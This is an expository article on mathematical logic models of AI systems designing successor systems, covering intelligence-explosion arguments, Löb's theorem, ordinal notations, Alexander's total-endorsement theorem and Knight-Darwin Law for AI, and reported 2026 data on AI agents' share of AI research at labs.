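# Formal models of AI systems that design their successors

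## How a chain of successors is put into mathematics

A machine that can design AI systems might design one that goes on to design others. Formal models describe this process as a chain in which a *parent* system T₀ designs a *child* T₁, which then becomes the parent of T₂, and so on. The models use tools from mathematical logic and the theory of computation, most of which date from the 1930s. With these tools, logicians have proved that a chain must stop after finitely many generations under some assumptions, and have constructed chains that never stop under others.

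The idea of machines designing their successors predates the formal models. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument has one step, from the first machine to the second, and he left its repetition implicit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes out the repetition as AI₁ creating AI₂, which creates AI₃. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, observe that Good's proposal had no mathematical framework.

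The step may not work even once. John von Neumann, who began thinking in the late 1940s about machines that build machines, suspected that machines below a critical size could only build something simpler than themselves, while those above it could build something at least as complex. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, take up this suggestion and note that von Neumann never precisely defined what he meant by complexity. Good's argument also lacks a precise definition of "better".

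To turn the argument into a theorem, an author has to specify what an agent is, what the parent knows about the child, what quantity is supposed to grow, and whether the chain can go on forever. Every model includes assumptions about all four, explicitly or implicitly. When two models predict different outcomes for a chain, it is usually because they differ in one of these assumptions.

Whether a chain of successors explodes can depend on how intelligence is measured. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) separates speed from intelligence: if two programs give the same answers and one is merely faster, it isn't clear that the faster one is more intelligent. He then considers a world in which the only activity is chess. Perfect play exists, so intelligence in that world has a ceiling, which he sets at 1. Suppose that at each time *t* before 1 the best program scores *t*. Its score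 approaches the ceiling without exploding. But on the scale 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, the same programs' scores go to infinity as *t* approaches 1. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible. The example also shows that a chain can improve at every generation without getting very far, since scores of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on rise forever and never pass 1.

Designing a successor does not guarantee any gain. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a population of programs that propose child programs, while humans decide how much computing resource each program's descendants get. This allocation is the program's fitness. In the simplest case, a single line of descent with one child per parent, fitness can follow any sequence of values, including one that shrinks to zero. Harris needs further assumptions for fitness to rise, including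 that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

Most of the quantitative literature uses growth equations, which describe the pace of unending improvement. A typical equation is dA/dt = kAʳ, where *A* is a system's capability, *k* is a constant, and *r* is the strength of the feedback. Capability grows exponentially if *r* = 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date if *r* is above 1. Ord shows that this second kind of growth also requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero, because with a fixed generation time capability stays finite at every date, however large the improvements. The equation already assumes that each system manages to produce a better one. The logical models leave out how long each generation takes and address whether generation *n* + 1 can exist at all, given what generation *n* is able to know.

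### An agent as a program, and an agent as a theory

Logicians have two standard ways of saying what an agent is.

In one approach, the agent is a program. A program is a finite text, and Kurt Gödel's numbering technique turns any finite text into a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) describes a version that replaces each symbol with a number and uses these numbers as exponents of successive primes, so that the sequence 2, 1, 3 becomes 2² · 3¹ · 5³ = 1500. Factorising the result recovers the sequence. Once every program has a code number, designing a child is an ordinary computation in which the parent runs and outputs the child's number. In Harris's model, which is of this kind, a parent's proposals are what the computer does when it runs the parent's code, and Harris thinks it unhelpful to speak of the program's intentions.

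Another approach treats the agent as a *theory*. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines a theory as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence, meaning that the set contains everything that follows from its sentences. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) identifies an agent with the set of sentences it knows, and compares such an agent to an intelligent system in an empty room, without stimulus or reward, that has nothing to do but enumerate theorems all day. This leaves out speed, perception, action and much else that makes a system useful, but it makes some vague questions exact. For example, the question of whether the parent trusts the child becomes whether the parent's set contains the sentence "everything in the child's set is true", or some weaker sentence like it.

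The program and theory pictures are connected because a program can list the sentences of a theory, but many different programs can list the same theory. A parent that has one of these programs may be unable to prove that another lists the same sentences. So "the parent knows the child" can mean two very different things: that the parent has the child's program text, or that it has proved something about what the program will produce.

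### Ordinals, and descents that have to end

Several of the models grade agents by ordinals instead of ordinary numbers. An ordinal can be thought of as a place in a queue, where the queue may be infinitely long. Line up the even numbers first and the odd numbers behind them:

0, 2, 4, 6, … , 1, 3, 5, 7, …

Suppose we list all the even numbers in increasing order, and then all the odd numbers. The even numbers take positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The number 1 comes after all of them, so its position is the first infinite ordinal, ω. The number 3 is at ω + 1 and the number 5 is at ω + 2. An item added after all the odd numbers is at ω + ω, or ω·2. The ordinals continue past this point, but ω·2 is far enough to see how the proofs work.

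These models use the fact that the ordinals are *well-founded*, meaning that there is no infinite descending sequence of them. A descent that starts at ω must first step to something smaller, and everything smaller than ω is a finite number. If that step goes to 1,000, at most 1,000 steps remain before the descent reaches 0. The first step could go to any finite *n*, so the length of the descent can't be bounded in advance, but the descent always ends. A descent from ω·2 has two such choices. Its first step might go to ω + *m*, after which it takes at most *m* steps to reach ω, and the next step must go to some finite *n*.

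Unlike the ordinals, the integers and the positive fractions allow sequences that decrease forever, such as 0, −1, −2, … and 1, 1/2, 1/4, …. If a theorem shows that every child ranks strictly below its parent, the chain must be finite when the ranks are ordinals, but it could be any length when they are fractions.

Well-foundedness does not stop ranks from rising forever. A chain with ranks 0, 1, 2, 3, … can continue without end and never reach ω. Alexander gives this as a reason for preferring ordinals to natural numbers. In one example, a master agent spends eternity designing agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all deliberately less intelligent than the master. If intelligence were a natural number, this would be impossible, because an endless climb through the natural numbers passes every fixed one. Alexander argues that the impossibility would come from the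 number system, not from intelligence itself, since with ordinals the master can have rank ω.

To reason about ordinals, a machine needs names for them. An *ordinal notation* is a program, or its code number, that stands for an ordinal. 𝒪 is the set of all such notations in the system Alexander uses.

### Listing, self-reference and halting

A set of numbers is *computably enumerable* if some program, left running forever, lists exactly its members, in any order and with repeats allowed. Wₙ is the set that the *n*th program lists. The prime numbers form a computably enumerable set, and so do the theorems of any theory whose axioms a program can recognise. A program can list the theorems by going through all finite texts, checking whether each is a correct proof, and printing the last line of each one that is. Alexander calls an agent *mechanical*, meaning that it could be a machine, when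 the set of sentences it knows is computably enumerable.

Listing a set is weaker than deciding membership in it. Every theorem eventually appears in a list of theorems, but the listing never confirms that a missing sentence isn't a theorem. An observer who has waited a very long time without seeing a sentence has very little evidence that it will never appear.

Programs can also make use of their own code. Here is an English sentence that does something similar:

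> Print the next phrase, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the next phrase, then print it again in quotation marks:"

A sentence can instruct its reader to write down that same sentence. It does this with two parts, an instruction and a quoted description, and uses the description twice, once as text to copy and once as text to quote. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has the same two-part structure, as Zhang and colleagues explain, with a working mechanism and a tape that carries the machine's description. A program that can reconstruct its own text can print it, measure it, alter it, or put a copy inside a child program.

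Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* makes this fully general. Let f(x, y) be any computable procedure that takes a program's code number x and some input y. Then there is a program with code number *e* such that, for every input y,

program *e*, run on y, behaves exactly as f(*e*, y).

By Kleene's recursion theorem, for any computable operation on a program's code, some program performs that operation on its own code. Programmers can therefore include the line "let *e* be my own code number" in any program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions*, Kleene published the theorem with little explanation in 1938, in the paper that introduced his ordinal notations.

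The *halting problem* is the problem of telling, from a program's code, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it for all programs, and the recursion theorem gives a short proof. Suppose that a program H always stops and always gives the right answer. Write a program D as follows:

1. Let *d* be my own code number.
2. Run H on *d*.
3. If the answer is "it stops", go into an endless loop. If the answer is "it runs forever", stop.

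Whichever answer H gives about D, D does the opposite. So H was wrong about D, and there is no such H.

The halting theorem rules out a single method that can determine, for every program, whether it stops. A parent may still be able to determine whether a particular child stops, and because it chooses its child, it could restrict itself to designs simple enough to analyse. The theorem doesn't establish how much the parent would give up by doing so.

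### What a theory can prove about itself

A theory of arithmetic is officially about numbers, but since proofs have code numbers too, it can also express facts about proofs. Checking whether a given text is a correct proof of φ in a theory T is mechanical. The statement that φ has a proof adds an unbounded search to this: there is some number that codes a proof of φ. Write □φ for that statement, T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ" and T ⊬ φ for "T does not prove φ". The consistency of T then becomes a sentence of arithmetic,

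Con(T) = ¬□(0 = 1),

or in words, no number codes a proof in T that 0 equals 1.

From here on T is a theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, assuming that it is consistent. In symbols:

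if T ⊬ 0 = 1, then T ⊬ Con(T).

The proof starts from a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G, so G amounts to "G has no proof in T". Suppose T proved G. Proofs can be checked in T, so T would also prove □G. But T would also derive ¬□G from G, which would make it inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G. *Gödel’s theorems* (Detlefsen 1998) describes how the second theorem comes from carrying out this argument inside T. T proves that if T is consistent, then G holds. If T also proved Con(T), it would therefore prove G, which is impossible if T is consistent.

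Adding Con(T) to T as an axiom gives a stronger theory that proves the consistency of T in one line. Like T, the new theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends this from consistency to trust in general. The sentence □φ → φ expresses that if T proves φ, then φ is true. It looks like the least that a reasoner should grant about its own proofs. Löb showed that T can prove it only where it is of no use:

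if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T proves φ itself. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1, because □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is another way of writing Con(T).

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, the statement that T has no proof of φ. T has no proof of φ exactly when T together with ¬φ is consistent, and T can prove this equivalence. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to T produces a contradiction, T already proves φ. This creates the *Löbian obstacle* for a parent trying to approve a child that reasons exactly as it does. The parent cannot prove its own reasoning sound, so it cannot prove the child's sound either.

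### Degrees of soundness

The severity of this problem depends on how much the parent needs to prove. Proving that the child is right about everything is a strong demand, and weaker ones may be enough. Logicians grade these demands by the kind of sentence they cover, and sort sentences by their quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is".

| Class | Form | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Π₁ | every number passes a mechanical check | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. |
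| Σ₁ | some number passes a mechanical check | Program *p* stops. |
| Σ₂ | there is an *m* such that every *n* passes a check involving *m* | Program *p* prints only finitely many lines. |
| Π¹₁ | for every set of numbers, some arithmetical condition holds | The ordering that program *p* computes has no infinite descent. |

One counterexample refutes a Π₁ sentence, and one witness establishes a Σ₁ sentence. Neither is enough for a Σ₂ sentence such as "there is a step after which *p* prints nothing". To verify it by observation, one would have to find that step and then watch *p* forever. Π¹₁ sentences are even harder to verify because they range over all sets of numbers, of which there are uncountably many. Con(T), the sentence that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, is Π₁. "This number is an ordinal notation" is Π¹₁.

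A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is *Π₁-sound* if it proves no false Π₁ sentence. For example, if a Π₁-sound theory proves that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then there is no exception. A theory is *sound* without qualification if everything it proves is true, including sentences such as "program *p* stops".

For theories with enough arithmetic, the first two of these coincide. Suppose T proves a false sentence of the form "every number passes the check", where the check is mechanical. Since the sentence is false, some number fails, say 4,712. T can verify this failure by calculation, so it also proves that 4,712 fails, which makes T inconsistent. Therefore, if such a theory is consistent, every Π₁ sentence it proves is true.

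Full soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. If T is a sound theory, then adding the false axiom ¬Con(T) gives a consistent theory, because T cannot prove Con(T) by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But the new theory falsely proves that a program searching for a proof of 0 = 1 in T will halt. A child that reasons in this theory can be trusted when it proves that a bad event will never happen, provided the event's absence can be checked at each moment, but it may be wrong when it proves that a search will eventually finish. Consistency is therefore enough for a parent that needs only the first kind of guarantee. A parent that also relies on the child's proofs that something will finish needs the child's theory to be at least Σ₁-sound, meaning that it proves no false Σ₁ sentence.

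Consistency can be written as a single sentence of arithmetic, and so can soundness for any fixed class of sentences, such as Σ₁ or Σ₂. Full soundness requires an infinite list, because Alfred Tarski showed that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The claim "everything T proves is true" therefore becomes one entry, □φ → φ, for each sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, T can prove exactly those entries for which it already proves φ.

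## Alexander's theorem: a parent that knows its child's code and truthfulness

A consistent theory cannot prove its own soundness, but it may be able to prove the soundness of another theory. A parent can therefore know that everything its child knows is true, as long as the child doesn't reason exactly as the parent does. In 2019, Alexander proved that if a parent knows this and also knows programs that list what the child knows, then the child ranks strictly below the parent on a scale of ordinals. If every parent in a chain knows both things about its child, the chain has to end.

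The scale grades agents by the ordinals they can name, so the theorem starts from a system of names.

### Programs that stand for ordinals

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, motivates the system by trying to describe an AI system that can write AI systems. He looks for a set of programs in which a program is a member exactly when everything it prints is a member. He needs such a set because "a program that prints programs" is too weak a description: the printed programs might be unable to write anything. "A program that prints programs that print programs" has the same problem one generation later, and so does every longer phrase of this kind at its last generation.

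The simplest member is the program `End`, which stops without printing anything and so prints nothing outside the set. The program `Print('End')` prints the text of `End` and stops, so it is a member too. Each member stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints. `End` stands for 0, `Print('End')` stands for 1, and a program that prints `Print('End')` stands for 2.

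To stand for ω, a program can print all of these finite cases:

1. Let X be the text `End`.
2. Print X.
3. Replace X with the text of a program that prints X, and go back to step 2.

This program prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, so it stands for ω, the smallest ordinal greater than all the finite ones. A program stands for ω + 1 if it prints the text of this program and then stops. The same three steps give a program for ω·2 if X starts as the text of the program for ω.

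| Programs printed | Ordinal of the program that prints them |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| the program for 0 | 1 |
| the programs for 0, 1, 2, … | ω |
| the program for ω | ω + 1 |
| the programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, … | ω·2 |
| the programs for ω, ω·2, ω·3, … | ω·ω, or ω² |

The last row is possible because the program for ω·3 consists of the same three steps, with the text of the program for ω·2 as the starting X. A program can generate the whole series by wrapping the same few lines around each previous text. Alexander sets further steps as exercises, up to the ordinal ε₀ (the smallest ε for which ω^ε = ε), and then invites the reader to go beyond it.

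An ordinal has many names in this system. A program that prints only the programs for 0, 2, 4, … also stands for ω, and every program that runs forever without printing anything stands for 0. Because of the halting problem, no general method can tell whether a program will ever print something, so none can recognise even all the names of 0.

### The set 𝒪

For the proofs, Alexander switches from program texts to code numbers. With Wₙ again standing for the set that the *n*th program lists, he defines 𝒪 as the smallest set of natural numbers such that, for every *n*,

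if Wₙ ⊆ 𝒪, then *n* ∈ 𝒪.

In words, if a program lists only notations, its own code number is a notation. The ordinal |*n*| of a notation *n* is the smallest ordinal greater than |*m*| for every *m* in Wₙ. The ordinals that have notations are the *computable ordinals*.

The word "smallest" excludes circular cases. By the recursion theorem, there is a program with code number *e* that lists only *e*. If *e* were a notation, |*e*| would have to be greater than |*e*|. The rule puts *e* into the set only if *e* is already in it, so a set without *e* also satisfies the rule, and the smallest set does not contain *e*.

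No program lists exactly the members of 𝒪. If a program *p* did, everything it listed would be a notation, so *p* would be a notation by the rule. Then *p* would appear in its own list, and |*p*| would again have to be greater than |*p*|.

The same reasoning applies to incomplete lists. If *p* lists some of the notations and nothing else, then *p* is itself a notation that is not on its own list, and its ordinal is greater than the ordinal of every notation on the list. Anyone who knows that *p* lists only notations therefore knows a notation that *p* does not list. Alexander's theorem applies this step to the list of notations that a child knows.

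### Agents and their axioms

Alexander's agents know sentences in a small formal language. The language has a name for every natural number, a symbol W(*x*, *y*) for "*x* is in the set that program *y* lists", a symbol O(*x*) for "*x* is in 𝒪", and an operator Kᵢ for each agent *i*, where Kᵢφ means "agent *i* knows φ". An agent can therefore know what another agent knows. For example, agent 4 may know K₅O(*n*), which means that agent 5 knows *n* is in 𝒪. Agent 4 can't conclude O(*n*) from this unless it trusts agent 5.

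Alexander leaves addition and multiplication out of the language to emphasise that his results don't depend on the self-referential sentences that Gödel used.

Every agent satisfies three axioms of knowledge:

- **E1:** The agent knows every logical truth.
- **E2:** If the agent knows φ → ψ and knows φ, then it knows ψ.
- **E3:** If the agent knows φ, then φ is true.

E3 makes the agent truthful, but the agent doesn't have to know that it is. Each agent is also mechanical, so some program lists everything it knows.

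Real systems make mistakes and don't draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. Alexander's *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a definition of knowledge for an idealised machine that understands English. The machine knows a sentence if it would eventually produce that sentence after being told to list everything it knows and left in isolation with unlimited time and memory.

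A program can list everything known by an agent that satisfies the axioms, but Alexander shows that no program can decide, for every sentence φ, whether the agent knows it. The agent therefore can't be a machine that answers yes or no whenever it is asked "Do you know φ?" Suppose such a machine always answered, never claimed to know a falsehood, and knew the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. By E2 it would also know all of their consequences, including "program *p* stops" for every *p* that does stop. Asking the machine whether it knows that sentence would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

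### An agent's level

An agent's *level*, written ‖Kᵢ‖, is the smallest ordinal greater than |*n*| for every *n* that the agent knows to be in 𝒪. Alexander calls this level the agent's intelligence. An agent that knows no notations has level 0, and one that knows notations for only 0, 1 and 2 has level 3.

Every mechanical agent that satisfies the axioms has a level, and the level is a computable ordinal. Since the agent is mechanical, some program *p* lists the numbers it knows to be notations. These numbers really are notations because the agent is truthful, so *p* is a notation too. By definition, |*p*| is then the agent's level. The agent can't know that *p* is a notation, because its level is by definition greater than the ordinal of every notation it knows.

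Alexander calls this intelligence because he thinks naming large ordinals takes pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalise. An agent that names an ordinal using certain techniques should also be able to repeat them. To name an ordinal larger than any it can reach by repetition, it has to find a new technique. He conjectures that each such advance requires strictly greater intelligence than the ones before it.

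Alexander compares a scale for measuring agents to a ladder that they climb. He argues that a ladder with a top rung is a poor test because it doesn't distinguish between the agents that reach the top. An infinite ladder can also be a poor test if some agents can climb to any rung on request. He considers this a weakness of Bill Hibbard's measure, which uses natural numbers. On the ordinal ladder, every mechanical agent has a rung it cannot reach, because no program lists all of 𝒪.

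This shows that the scale never runs out, but it doesn't show that reaching a higher level requires more intelligence. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts that ε₀ is an ordinal because its mathematics professor said so. This raises the agent's level above ε₀ even though it hasn't invented anything. A designer could do the same for a very limited agent by giving it one true sentence O(*n*), where |*n*| is enormous.

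A more general objection is that the level measures only mathematical knowledge. Alexander accepts this and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. He agrees with the AI researcher Pei Wang that an AI system is much more than a set of mathematical facts, and he allows that a system could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals. Even within mathematics, an agent at a higher level may not know everything an agent at a lower level knows.

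### Total endorsement

Let Kᵢ be the parent and Kⱼ the child. In Alexander's definition, the parent *totally endorses* the child if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Truthfulness:** For every formula φ, the parent knows Kⱼφ → φ, for all values of any variables in φ.
- **Code:** For every formula φ with one free variable *x*, there is a number *n* such that the parent knows ∀*x*(Kⱼφ ↔ W(*x*, *n*)).

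The truthfulness condition is the schema for full soundness, with "the child knows φ" in place of "T proves φ". For the formula O(*x*), for example, the code condition requires the parent to know a particular program that lists exactly the numbers the child knows to be notations. The program may be different for each formula, so this condition is weaker than knowing one program for everything the child knows.

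To meet the code condition, the parent must know that its program produces what the child knows, so having a copy of the child's source code is not enough. Alexander describes how an ideal parent could get this knowledge from the source code. It writes a simulator that takes the code of any AI system and computes what that system would print if it were switched on in an empty room and ordered to list ordinal notations forever. The parent then inserts the child's code into the simulator. It never has to run the result, so the argument holds even if simulating the child requires far too much computation.

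The theorem also requires agents to have *rudimentary knowledge of ordinals*, meaning that they know

∀*y*(∀*x*(W(*x*, *y*) → O(*x*)) → O(*y*)).

This sentence restates the rule for 𝒪, that a program that lists only notations is itself a notation. The agents don't have to know that 𝒪 is the smallest set with this property. The sentence would also hold if 𝒪 contained every number.

### The proof

The theorem of 2019 is that if agents have rudimentary knowledge of ordinals and Kᵢ totally endorses Kⱼ, then ‖Kᵢ‖ > ‖Kⱼ‖.

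The first half of the proof follows what the parent can work out:

1. By the code condition for O(*x*), there is a number *n* such that the parent knows this: for every *x*, the child knows O(*x*) exactly when *x* is in Wₙ.
2. By the truthfulness condition, the parent knows that for every *x*, if the child knows O(*x*), then O(*x*) is true.
3. It follows logically that everything in Wₙ is a notation. By E1 and E2, the parent knows this too.
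4. The parent knows that any program that lists only notations is itself a notation. It therefore knows O(*n*).

The second half compares the levels:

5. By E3, what the parent knows is true. Wₙ therefore really is the set of notations that the child knows.
6. |*n*| is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of everything in Wₙ. This is the definition of the child's level, so |*n*| = ‖Kⱼ‖.
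7. The parent knows that *n* is a notation, so its own level is greater than |*n*|. Therefore ‖Kᵢ‖ > ‖Kⱼ‖.

The proof uses only a small part of total endorsement. The parent relies on the child's truthfulness, and on a program for the child's knowledge, only for sentences of the form O(*x*). Even if the parent distrusted everything else the child claims to know, the child would still rank below it. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) proves this version of the theorem for theories that contain Peano arithmetic.

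However, "*n* is a notation" is a Π¹₁ sentence, so a parent that trusts its child only on Π₁ sentences doesn't satisfy the reduced conditions, and the theorem places no limit on the child's level.

### A child at level ω

Suppose a child knows O(*n*) for exactly the code numbers of the finite series, `End`, `Print('End')` and so on. It can name only the ordinals 0, 1, 2, …, so its level is ω.

The child could even have the text of the program that prints this whole series. For each program in the series, the child knows separately that the program is a notation. But it doesn't know the general sentence that everything in the series is a notation, and no finite set of the separate facts implies it. Without that sentence, the child can't use the rule to conclude that the program for ω is a notation.

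A parent that totally endorses this child knows a program *p* that lists exactly the notations the child knows, and it knows that the child is right about all of them. So, without studying the notations themselves, the parent knows that everything *p* lists is a notation, and therefore that *p* is one. Since |*p*| = ω, the parent's level is at least ω + 1.

The theorem still allows a parent to design a truthful child at a higher level. Suppose a truthful agent A knows its own code, and therefore knows a program *q* that lists exactly the notations A knows. A can design a child B that knows everything A knows, plus the sentence O(*q*) and whatever follows from it. Because A is truthful, *q* lists only notations, so O(*q*) is true and B is truthful too. A's level is |*q*|, so B's level is at least one higher.

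A has now designed a better child by Alexander's measure, but it cannot know that B is truthful. If A knew this, it would know O(*q*), and its own level would be greater than |*q*|, which is impossible. More generally, if a child's level is equal to or higher than its parent's, the parent either doesn't know which notations the child knows or doesn't know that the child is right about them. In this case, A knows which notations B knows but doesn't know that B is right about them.

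### Why the chain must end

The theorem implies that there is no infinite chain of agents with rudimentary knowledge of ordinals in which each agent totally endorses the next. In such a chain, each agent's level would be strictly lower than that of the agent before it, so the levels would form an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, and no such sequence exists.

This corollary is only about which agents know the code and truthfulness of which others. Its proof uses levels, but the result itself doesn't mention intelligence. Alexander points out that a reader who rejects his measure of intelligence still has to accept that a chain of total endorsement is finite.

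The corollary also rules out circular endorsement. An agent A can't totally endorse itself, because the sequence A, A, A, … would be an infinite chain. William Reinhardt had already proved in 1985 that a mechanical knowing agent cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. Two agents can't totally endorse each other either, because A, B, A, B, … would never end, and the same is true of any larger ring of agents.

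A chain can still be very long. If the level-ω child from the example designs and totally endorses its own child, that child's level could be any finite number, so there is no fixed limit on how many generations can follow.

Alexander shows that there are families of agents in which some agents totally endorse others. He starts from any well-founded ordering of the natural numbers that a program can list, and constructs a theory for each number. Each theory contains a code for every theory in the family, including itself, and has axioms stating that the theories below it in the ordering are true. The codes come from the recursion theorem, which gives a program that lists what all the theories prove, even though the theories mention that program's own number. Alexander proves that the theories are true by working up the ordering. Each theory's axioms state the truth only of theories below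 it, so it is true if they are. The proof still works if the rule for 𝒪 is added to the axioms, because the rule is true and doesn't mention any of the theories.

For example, the ordering could put A₀ below A₁, A₁ below A₂ and so on, with one master agent above them all. The master then totally endorses infinitely many agents, although every chain descending from it is finite.

The theories in this family know their own codes but not their own truthfulness. Alexander constructs another family in which each theory asserts its own truth and the truth of the theories below it, but has exact codes only for those below. A theory with both kinds of knowledge about itself, along with rudimentary knowledge of ordinals, would totally endorse itself.

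The corollary depends on the assumption about ordinals. Alexander also proves that if the language has no symbol for 𝒪, there are infinite descending chains of true theories in which each theory contains the code of the next and asserts that the next is true.

### The Knight-Darwin Law for AI

In 2019, Alexander applied the theorem to an intelligence explosion. If system S₁ designs system S₂, he argues, S₁ presumably knows S₂'s code. And if S₂ is meant to be highly intelligent, S₁ should design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods. He concludes that S₁ would totally endorse S₂, so S₂ would have a lower level than S₁ and the process could not repeat forever. In support, he quotes Gödel's remark that a "creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures".

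This argument has a gap, because a parent that wants a truthful child may not know that it has built one. Agent A in the example above knew the code of the truthful child it designed, but could not know that the child was truthful. Alexander claims only that an explosion is not a foregone conclusion, even if AI becomes sufficiently advanced.

In 2020, Alexander restated the result as a counterpart to a principle in biology. The Knight-Darwin Law, named after Charles Darwin and the horticulturist Thomas Andrew Knight, holds that there is no infinite sequence of organisms in which each is the only parent of the next. Even plants that normally fertilise themselves occasionally cross with others. For instance, a storm might damage the part of a plant that holds in its pollen, releasing the pollen into the air.

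In Alexander's version for AI, there is no infinite sequence of truthful AI systems in which each system creates the next and knows that system's code and truthfulness. He adds a second form, which assumes that a sole creator always knows its child's code. If every parent in an infinite line of systems knows that its child is truthful, then some children must have more than one creator, none of which knows the child's full code. Unlike the biological law, which is a generalisation from observation, the AI version follows mathematically from its assumptions.

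Under this law, a child could still run much faster than its parent and do better at practical tasks while having a lower level. Alexander compares this with the hydra game, which the logicians Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris introduced in 1982. A player cuts heads off a hydra, and the hydra grows new ones, often many more than it lost. But the hydra always dies eventually, because each cut lowers an ordinal that measures its structure.

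The theorem also covers a system that rewrites itself, if one treats the new version as the child. It applies when the old version knows the new version's code and truthfulness in advance.

Leaving part of the design to chance doesn't help the parent either. Suppose the parent picks its child at random from *k* candidates, Y₁ to Y*ₖ*, and knows their codes but not which one it picked. Alexander argues that if the parent knows the child is truthful, it must know that every candidate is truthful, because otherwise it couldn't rule out having picked an untruthful one. The theorem then applies to each candidate, so they all rank below the parent, and so does the child.

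The number of candidates makes no difference. A parent that knows they are all truthful can write one program that runs through all their lists of notations in turn. That program is itself a notation, and its ordinal is at least as high as every candidate's level. This also works for infinitely many candidates if the parent has a program that generates them and knows the general statement that all of them are truthful.

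However, Alexander's argument assumes that the parent knows nothing about the result of the draw. Suppose that a reliable outside inspector examines the chosen child and reports only that it is truthful. The parent then knows that its child is truthful without knowing that every candidate is. It still doesn't know which candidate it picked, so it doesn't know the child's code. The theorem therefore no longer limits the child's level.

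## Whether Alexander's assumptions fit trained AI systems

Alexander's theorem applies to a parent that knows programs listing what its child knows, and also knows that the child is truthful. He thinks a designer would normally know both. But today's AI systems are produced by training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers until a network performs well, and nobody writes down what the network will know. Whether the theorem constrains such systems depends on what a designer can still know about them.

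### How AI systems help to build their successors

By 2026, AI systems did much of the work of building the next AI systems, but none did all of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. People still chose the goals. In one project, Anthropic had Claude agents work on the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves, although people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

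In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular public figures on AI's part in AI research and development. The figures use a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, which corresponds to AL4, means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. None of the measured work reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at that level would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it by itself.

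OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The agents succeeded at some tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of those successes. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers devise a change, write evaluations for it, test it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge the changes that work into a core training run. Anthropic describes most AI progress similarly: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again".

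Some outside evidence is also available second-hand, from Globaia's summary of an investigation that the independent evaluator METR conducted inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to that summary, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

No current AI system designs its successor alone, as the parent in Alexander's argument does. The closest equivalent to that parent is a company, with its staff, agents and computers. Alexander's argument is about a future system, but that system would probably still use training, so the assumptions about code and truthfulness need to be checked for it too.

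### Knowing the code of a trained child

Alexander takes the fact that one system designs another as strong evidence that the designer knows the other's code. The obvious objection is that the designer of a trained system writes only the training program, which then produces the successor as a huge file of numbers.

The training program, the data, and a random seed together determine those numbers. The seed is a number the computer uses to generate every random choice during training, such as the network's starting values and the order of the data.

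Suppose the parent knows all three. Training is then an ordinary computation with one possible result, provided that the hardware always does its arithmetic in the same order. The parent can write this program:

1. Run the training program on the data with the seed.
2. Put the resulting network in an empty room and order it to list ordinal notations forever.
3. Print whatever it lists.

The parent now has a program for the child's notations, even before training begins. As with Alexander's simulator, the parent never has to run it.

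The code condition is therefore easier to meet than it looks. A parent can meet it without knowing what the child will list. Nobody fully understands a large trained network, but this makes it hard to meet a different condition, knowing that the network is truthful.

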